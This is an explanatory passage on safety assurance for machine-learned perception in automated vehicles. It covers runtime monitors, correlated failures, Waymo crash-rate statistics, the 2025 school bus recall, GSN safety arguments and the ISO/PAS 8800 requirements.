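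The monitor did better when a low sun blinded the camera and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames. It raised an alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who disappeared from the network's detections without leaving the area. If the pedestrian had first come into view during the glare, the monitor would have had no earlier track and could not have raised an alarm this way.

Yang and Wang argue that such a monitor can help meet an ASIL D safety goal. They would pair the network with a simpler monitor, developed for example to ASIL B, and a verified way to stop. But under ISO 26262, if a team splits an ASIL D requirement and assigns ASIL B to one part, the other part also needs ASIL B. Each part must also satisfy the original requirement on its own. A monitor that gets its pedestrian data only from the network cannot do this when the network fails to report a pedestrian.

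The car also has to stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 30 metres away, the monitor must detect the failure within the first 11 metres, or about 0.8 seconds. The experiment measured detection but did not test whether the car could stop. FAME can support the safety goal for the failures its rules describe if the response is fast enough. Yang and Wang acknowledge that the quality of its specifications limits how well it works.

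### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor needs no rule about pedestrians or signs, because it estimates how unlike the training data an image is. A simple version uses the network's own scores. It converts them into probabilities that add up to 1, and flags the image if the highest probability is low:

probability of class k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Suppose a network gives an image scores of 4 for "stop sign", 1 for "speed limit sign" and 0 for "no sign". The highest probability is then 0.94. For a second image with scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the highest probability is only 0.40, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 flags that image. Other monitors compare the activations inside the network with those recorded during training.

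This kind of monitor can reveal an unwritten requirement. If cars keep flagging signs half covered in snow, an engineer who looks at the images may notice that nobody decided how much of a sign must be visible. But the monitor would probably not flag the crossing guards' mislabelled signs in the earlier example, because they are familiar from training.

Yang and Wang note that these detectors depend on the model and dataset and give no firm guarantee. They can also raise too many false alarms. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 raises about 11 false alarms an hour. That rate may be acceptable for choosing images for people to review, but not for triggering emergency stops.

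### Two channels that fail together

A car can use a second channel that doesn't depend on the camera network, such as lidar for obstacles or a stored map for stop signs. Suppose the camera channel misses one sign in 1,000 and the map lacks one in 100. If these failures were independent, both channels would miss the same sign in one case out of 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of the camera's misses have a cause that also affects the map. For example, a road crew might put up a temporary sign of an unusual design, which the network does not recognise and the map does not yet contain. The probability that both miss a sign is then

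0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00006

That is six signs in 100,000, or six times as many as the calculation gives when it assumes the channels fail independently. A safety argument that relies on two channels therefore needs evidence about their shared causes of failure, and a team can look only for the causes it thinks of.

Stopping is not always safe either. Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026) reports that driverless taxis froze and blocked other cars in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put the traffic lights out.

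### Crash rates over driven miles

A crash rate measures how well the whole vehicle meets its safety goals in the mix of conditions the fleet encounters. It reflects failures in the detector, tracker, planner and brakes, and in the interactions between them. Counting the pedestrians a car hits doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels, so a missing requirement that causes crashes will affect the rate even if no component test covers it.

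Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, because it publishes its mileage. US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, but they don't have to report miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, which doesn't require mileage data but also doesn't measure how often the companies' vehicles crash.

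The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It removed duplicates and minor incidents from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, leaving only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The comparison group was all human driving in the same places over the same period, about 222 billion miles.

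Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 220.6 million driverless miles by March 2026. The ranges in this table come from a simple calculation based on the crash counts. It assumes that crashes are independent and that the human crash rate is known exactly, so the ranges reflect only chance variation in the counts.

| Source | Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Reduction against human drivers | 95% range |
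|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Police-reportable | 64 | 68% | 59–75% |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | About 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | About 3 | 94% | 83–99% |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's total exceeded 270 million miles, and the company reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million of the earlier miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

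Comparisons with human drivers depend on which drivers and cars are included, because some people drive drunk or tired and many drive older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study over 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for newer ones. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

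Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the districts where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report, but not for the time of day. The benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities have no significant snow, so the results provide little evidence about driving on freeways or in snow.

An average can also hide local differences. IIHS found a rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Most of Waymo's figures also combine miles from many software versions, so a fault in the newest version may barely change the total.

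### Why the miles say little about fatal crashes

Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles. To see why, suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Over 270 million miles, a fleet with the same risk would expect 2.7 fatal crashes. The probability that it has none by luck is

e^(−2.7) ≈ 0.07

Even a perfect record would therefore fall just short of the usual 95% confidence that the fleet is better than human drivers. A fleet whose true rate was only 20% lower than the human rate would need about 5.4 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing that it was better. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and at that pace it would take about 27 years to drive 5.4 billion.

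The figures for serious injuries make a large increase in deaths less likely, because they include fatal crashes. But they don't show that deaths have fallen by the same share, since some causes of fatal crashes may rarely cause lesser injuries.

### The school bus recall

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. US school buses fold out a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after slowing down or stopping for them.

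Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

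| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on too early, the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal schedule |
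| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's field monitoring found the first case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a media report about a car in Atlanta, from which the agency learned of the problem. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past the extended stop arm, near students who were getting off. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. There were no collisions, so crash rates would not have included any of these incidents.

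Staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of a bus's way are both sensible rules, but the cars got the priority between them wrong. Waymo has not published its internal specification, so the priority may have been missing from it, or specified but badly implemented. A search for runtime errors would find nothing wrong in either case. The software had already recognised the bus, so a monitor could have caught the behaviour if someone had thought to include a rule that a car waiting for a bus with active signals must not move.

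The fix added the missing priority, so avoiding an obstruction no longer outweighs waiting for a school bus. Waymo validated the fix before installing it, according to the filing, which does not describe the method. Random encounters would make a weak test. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If that means 3,000 times, 12 citations in about seven weeks is one per 1,750 encounters, and a test of 300 random encounters would have an 84% chance of finding no violations even with the faulty software. A better test would deliberately recreate the conflict, with buses in many positions and at every stage of loading.

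NHTSA's definition of the problem could help with such a test. The definition in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so, or is just finishing, and passing at any time while the stop arm is out. It is broader than the recall's description, which covers flashing red lights and an extended arm. In the letter, NHTSA also asks how Waymo detects stopped school buses and what part its remote assistants play.

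### Whether the fix closed the gap

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in which remote assistance played a part. It happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, about two months after the fix. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with strobing red lights and two extended stop arms, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

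The new priority rule could not prevent this, because it applies only once the system accepts that the signals are active. The person serving as the second channel gave the wrong answer. A monitor with the rule suggested above would have had the same weakness unless it treated a doubtful signal as active. This would keep cars waiting whenever the software misread a parked bus, so Waymo would still have to decide when the cars may leave.

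By late January, Austin's school district had recorded at least four violations since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo had met with the district in December to review data on light patterns and conditions around school buses, which suggests that recognising the signals was part of the problem.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo completed the fix. The fix did not make the cars reliably stay stopped for school buses, though it may have removed the conflict between the two rules.

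Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Later changes may have helped, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a person records it. The number of stopped buses the cars handled correctly over the same months would be stronger evidence.

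### Restricting where the cars drive

In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo responded to a gap differently, by limiting when or where its cars could drive while it worked on permanent fixes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could slow down but fail to stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* describes at least 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo responded to these by restricting freeway driving.

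These restrictions shrink the operational design domain, which lets the vehicle avoid the dangerous situation before anyone has specified the correct behaviour for it. Austin's school district similarly asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo refused, according to the district. The company said it performed better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Human drivers also encounter far more buses, so a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

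### Evidence that comes after exposure

Field evidence comes only after people have been exposed to the risk. Eight weeks passed between the first known school bus case and the end of the November update. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in that time, some of them past children getting on and off buses.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA says Waymo reported minor injuries. The crash closely resembles the hypothetical case in which Nolte and colleagues traced a collision to a specification that ignored hidden pedestrians. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model predicted an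 attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. Fast braking does not show that this intended behavior was adequate, because a suitable requirement might have had the car approach more slowly.

Developers can limit exposure by starting with a small fleet and using its record to justify a larger one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping", consider it inevitable, and offer a statistical method for limiting the risk. But problems take longer to appear in a smaller fleet. If a twentieth of Waymo's cars had received the August release, they would have drawn 0.6 citations on average in the seven weeks that produced 12, and the fault might have gone unnoticed until the other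 cars had it too.

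## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

Before a car goes into service, its developers have only separate pieces of evidence, such as proofs about code, test results and records of how people labelled images. None of these alone shows that the car will stop at stop signs. A safety argument connects them to this safety goal through a series of claims that a reviewer can check one at a time.

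### Goal Structuring Notation

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a symbol for each kind of element:

- A goal is a claim that can be true or false, such as "the detector meets its requirements in fog".
- A strategy explains how a goal follows from smaller goals, for example by treating light, medium and thick fog separately.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
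- Context and assumptions state the conditions under which a claim applies, such as "UK roads without snow".

Arrows lead from the top goal through strategies and smaller goals to the evidence. A goal with nothing below it is unfinished, so a reviewer can easily see where evidence is missing, but a goal missing from the diagram is much harder to notice.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that GSN shows how an argument is structured but does not check its content. GSN gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough, and teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

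### The argument for the stop-sign detector

Hawkins builds a five-part argument for the British traffic-sign detector, covering the detector requirements, the network requirements, the data, the choice of network and the verification. Burton and Herd use a similar structure for learned components in general and add a claim about operation. The table combines the two structures. Its top goal is that, within the operational design domain, the detector performs well enough for the car to stop where it must.

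| Claim | Evidence for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Execution: the car's computer runs the trained network as designed | Static analysis, coding rules, time and memory bounds, interference tests |
| Requirements: meeting the detector's requirements is enough for the safety goal | Hazard analysis, braking calculation, list of road conditions |
| Data: the images suit the requirements | Checks of the camera, sign types, boxes and weather conditions |
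| Design: this type of network can meet the requirements | Comparison of candidate networks, development log, backup channels |
| Performance: the trained network meets the requirements | Tests on independently prepared images, haze test, robustness proofs |
| Operation: the argument remains valid in service | Monitors, field reports, procedures for restricting or updating the system |

The execution claim is an addition, since Hawkins, like Burton and Herd, leaves hardware faults and ordinary software faults to a separate argument. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division, in which ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and ISO 26262 covers the parts that are not AI, such as conventional code that prepares the camera images.

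Most generic checks belong under the execution claim, which connects results from a development computer to the car. Burton and Herd mention that the car's hardware may calculate with different precision, or developers may have removed parts of the network to make it fit. So the team also needs to run the same images on the development computer and the car's computer and compare the outputs.

Robustness proofs belong under performance, but they need an extra claim that a network with this property misses fewer signs on the road. A reviewer should object if an engineer also lists the static analysis there, because the detector with swapped labels would pass it too.

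The design claim also requires knowledge of the task. Hawkins's team trained many candidate networks, starting from one developed for an autonomous truck, and chose a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other candidate was better on both missed and false signs. Several networks can meet this condition. For example, one might miss 1% of signs and report a false sign in 2% of empty frames, while another misses 2% and reports a false sign in 1%. The team then has to decide which error is more dangerous in traffic.

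### Three places where confidence can fail

Burton and Herd evaluate such arguments with a method that Hawkins and three colleagues published in 2011. It identifies three kinds of assertion that a safety argument relies on:

- Asserted context: the stated conditions and assumptions are correct. Hawkins's team assumed, for instance, that a truck and the target vehicle encounter similar enough scenes for the truck's network to be a good starting point.
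- Asserted evidence: a result is trustworthy and relevant to its claim. The haze test is relevant only if artificial haze affects the network as real fog does.
- Asserted inference: the smaller claims together imply the larger one. Hawkins's example infers that an average precision of 0.90 satisfies the limits on missed signs, false signs and position.

For each assertion, the team should give reasons to believe it, identify the remaining doubts and explain why they are acceptable.

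The specification gap affects the evidence, inferences and context in a safety argument. In Burton and Herd's example of a pedestrian detector, the team can offer only a qualitative definition as evidence that it has adequately defined the possible inputs, because nobody fully understands what counts as a pedestrian. This weakens the inference that the chosen requirements cover every dangerous error. It also weakens the context for a monitor that detects unfamiliar images, because the team cannot say exactly which images are familiar.

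If the team's definition of a stop sign mentions only signs on posts, it leaves out the sign held up by a crossing guard, and the evidence for the definition is incomplete. The inference from the detector's requirements to the safety goal then fails, because a detector can meet the requirements and still miss the guard's sign. The performance test takes its labels from the same definition, so its result still looks good. Every goal in the diagram can therefore have evidence below it even though the argument is wrong.

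Burton and Herd also express the link between tests and the road as an approximation:

share of test samples with property P ≈ probability on the road that the guarantee holds

Both sides of the approximation count only inputs that meet the stated assumptions. The approximation uses a finite set of samples in place of all the inputs the car could meet on the road, which requires evidence that the samples are representative. It also uses a measurable property, such as the overlap between bounding boxes, in place of the guarantee that the car needs, which requires an inference from the property to the guarantee. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the "assurance gap".

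### Levels of uncertainty

Burton and Herd use four levels of uncertainty to judge how serious a doubt is. The table applies them to the earlier example of a test with 2,995 signs and no misses.

| Level | What is uncertain | In the stop-sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation | Another 2,995 signs might include a miss |
| 2 | Statistical confidence | The test rules out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, not certainty |
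| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | The signs may not represent the roads where the car will drive |
| 4 | Whether the team understands the problem's structure | The team may have overlooked a kind of sign |

Under this definition, an argument deserves high confidence only if its assertions have no more than mild uncertainty at all four levels. Uncertainty is mild when there is enough information for a precise judgement. A test with ten times as many signs reduces uncertainty at the first two levels, but hardly changes it at the other two if the team collects and labels the signs in the same way.

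### Review and numerical confidence

In a qualitative review, people look for reasons why the argument might be wrong. Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, builds this search into the argument. Chen and colleagues explain that it adds defeaters, which are explicit objections to a claim. The team must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the data claim, a defeater could be "the labelling instructions omit signs that people hold". The team could respond by relabelling the images and repeating the test, or by keeping the car off roads that have crossing guards.

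A review can find a mistake that no calculation would reveal, but only if a reviewer thinks of it. Chen and colleagues try to make omissions less likely with a template that divides development into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. Each step in these phases has six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Software draws the diagrams from spreadsheets of claims and evidence.

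Chen and colleagues present the template as a way to make arguments complete. It ensures that a team considers every heading, which is useful when the argument has hundreds of claims, but the team can still miss details under a heading. For example, a team might consider road signs under "environment" without realizing that crossing guards carry them.

Numerical methods try to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Suppose the stop-sign argument needs all six claims in the table, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all six are true is

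0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If reviewers are 95% confident in each of six claims, their confidence that all six are true can be anywhere between 70% and 95%, depending on how the claims are related. If the claims are independent, the reviewers would need to be about 99.1% confident in each one to be 95% confident in all six.

This calculation shows that small doubts add up, and it can help a team decide where more evidence would be most useful. But the result depends on the numbers the reviewers supply. If another reviewer is only 60% confident in the data claim, the first result falls from 0.74 to 0.46, and no measurement determines which reviewer is right. The 0.74 expresses belief in the claims, so it does not mean that the car misses 26% of signs.

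Burton and Herd list several more refined methods. Some use Bayes' rule, and others use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets reviewers leave part of their belief undecided. A reviewer might assign 0.6 to "the data claim is true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.3 to neither, so confidence in the claim lies between 0.6 and 0.9. A third approach counts how many identified doubts the team has eliminated, for example five out of eight, without converting the count into a probability. But a team could raise the proportion by adding a trivial doubt and answering it, and the count leaves out any doubt that nobody has identified.

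Burton and Herd conclude that numerical methods remain subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement because they need reliable initial confidence values. They recommend combining quantitative evidence with qualitative arguments. For the stop-sign detector, statistics can support a limit on the miss rate for a defined set of signs, but reviewers have to justify how that set is defined.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

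ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety argument but does not say how good a detector must be. In its introduction, ISO says that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Each project therefore has to make its own argument. Hawkins summarises the main duties:

- The team must trace every AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of failure. It must also justify that the requirements are adequate.
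- It must tell the vehicle's developers where the AI system fails its requirements or meets them for only some inputs.
- It must analyse the datasets for shortcomings that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures.
- It must assess how differences between the development computer and the car's computer could affect safety.
- It must test the AI system against pass/fail criteria and look for unintended behaviour.
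- It must validate the AI system after integration into the vehicle.

Because a component's limitations must be reported, the vehicle's developers can compensate for them. Suppose tests show that the detector is reliable only when a sign is at least 30 pixels wide. With the camera assumed earlier, a sign 75 centimetres wide reaches that size at 25 metres. With the same half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², a car can stop within 25 metres only from about 44 km/h or less. The developers can make the argument valid again by lowering the speed limit in the operational design domain from 50 to 44 km/h.

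Tracing shows that each existing requirement has a reason, but it doesn't reveal missing requirements, because they leave no broken links. The dataset analysis is more likely to find the crossing guards' signs, because it requires someone to ask what the images and labels leave out.

Hawkins's example describes tests of the component but no validation in the vehicle. Such validation could reveal, for instance, that the tracker takes longer than the time assumed in the braking calculation.

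ISO/PAS 8800 also covers periodic re-evaluation of the argument while the cars are in service. Burton and Herd write that if observations contradict an assumption, the developer may have to restrict the system or take it out of service until a new argument is ready. They add that an update must not make other safety properties unacceptably worse. If retraining raises the detection rate for snowy signs from 67% to 95% but lowers it at dusk from 99% to 97%, the team has to decide whether the car is safer overall. In a town where 1% of signs have snow on them and 20% of encounters happen at dusk, the update would cause more misses than it prevents.

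### The status of the standards and UN rules

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It abandoned proposals to split the document into two parts that would also have been provisional specifications, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define terms and concepts, and Part 2 is to set general requirements for any AI technology and application. Later parts can add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. Because the Part 2 requirements are general, they can oblige a team to define a stop sign but cannot supply the definition.

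Two technical reports are also in preparation. The German standards body DIN lists them under the titles *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and says both were begun on 2 June 2026. The second could be useful, since Burton and Herd noted in 2023 that the industry had not agreed on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned component.

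ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. For approval of automated lane keeping systems, however, UN Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to give the approval authority a documented analysis of how the system deals with hazards, which the authority then assesses. This analysis is in substance a safety argument, although the regulation doesn't prescribe a notation such as GSN. UN experts have also drafted a wider regulation on automated driving, under which manufacturers would submit a safety case.

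A separate UN document on AI in vehicles is at an earlier stage. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal of 21 July 2026 to reorganise the draft. The new version would define which uses of AI in regulated safety systems it covers and discuss concepts that recur in international standards. As a reference document, it would probably guide regulators rather than require a safety argument for each learned component.

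### A narrower task: estimating battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates the charge remaining in an electric car's battery. If the network estimates 70% when the battery is 95% full, a charger that relies on the estimate would try to add another 30% of the battery's capacity. Overcharging can overheat the battery and, in extreme cases, lead to thermal runaway, in which heat causes reactions that release more heat.

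The design adds a simple monitor that contains no AI. It checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before thermal runaway occurs. Much of the safety argument can then rest on the monitor, which engineers can specify and test with conventional methods.

Skoglund and colleagues warn that this works fully only if the monitor can intervene in every kind of network failure. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. In their design, the monitor handles only some of the failures, so they also examine what the network does when its inputs are wrong. They consider four kinds of sensor failure: values that are out of range, off by a constant amount, stuck or oscillating. They test robustness by disturbing the sensor inputs and observing the estimate.

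Estimating battery charge still involves a learned component that people cannot easily interpret, and the training data may become outdated as batteries age. But the specification gap is much smaller than for stop signs. Charge is a physical quantity, so a team can write "the estimate shall be within 5 percentage points" and check it in a laboratory by fully discharging the battery. The most dangerous error also has physical signs that a simple device can measure, whereas a monitor has no such measurement for detecting a missed stop sign.

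### Whether a convincing argument is possible for perception

Hawkins concludes that the evidence from the worked example creates a "compelling" safety argument for the sign detector. ISO similarly describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering properties that can support "a convincing safety assurance claim". In this view, requirements, data, design and tests each reduce a different doubt, so no single test has to prove that the detector is safe. The team repeats the process when it finds a weakness.

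Burton and Herd are more sceptical. They distinguish three situations:

| Environment and task | Learned system | Convincing argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Very uncertain | Well understood | Perhaps eventually, with continuous evaluation |
| Well defined | Poorly understood | Perhaps |
| Very uncertain | Poorly understood | "Not conceivable" with current methods |

They cite earlier work in which Burton and colleagues made a convincing safety argument for a simple learned function that helps control a car's chassis. The engineers could establish properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. The battery estimator probably belongs in the second row, and a deep network that detects pedestrians on any city street in the third.

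Hawkins's example does not refute this. It describes a single iteration, and its argument depends on wrongly inferring from average precision that the detector meets its requirements. A team could fix that by testing each requirement separately, but it would still need to define what counts as an applicable stop sign. Burton and Herd's conclusion is a judgement rather than a proof, and it dates from 2023. Waymo's crash record has grown considerably since then and can support a vehicle-level claim, but only for cars already in service.

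The two positions are closest where developers can restrict the task. Suppose a shuttle drives a fixed route with 30 permanent stop signs. The team can map the signs and program the shuttle to stop at all 30, whatever the camera detects. The network then matters only for temporary and handheld signs, so much less of the safety argument is uncertain. A rule to stop for any obstacle would cover a crossing guard standing in the shuttle's lane, but the shuttle would still need the camera to detect a sign held up by a guard on the kerb.
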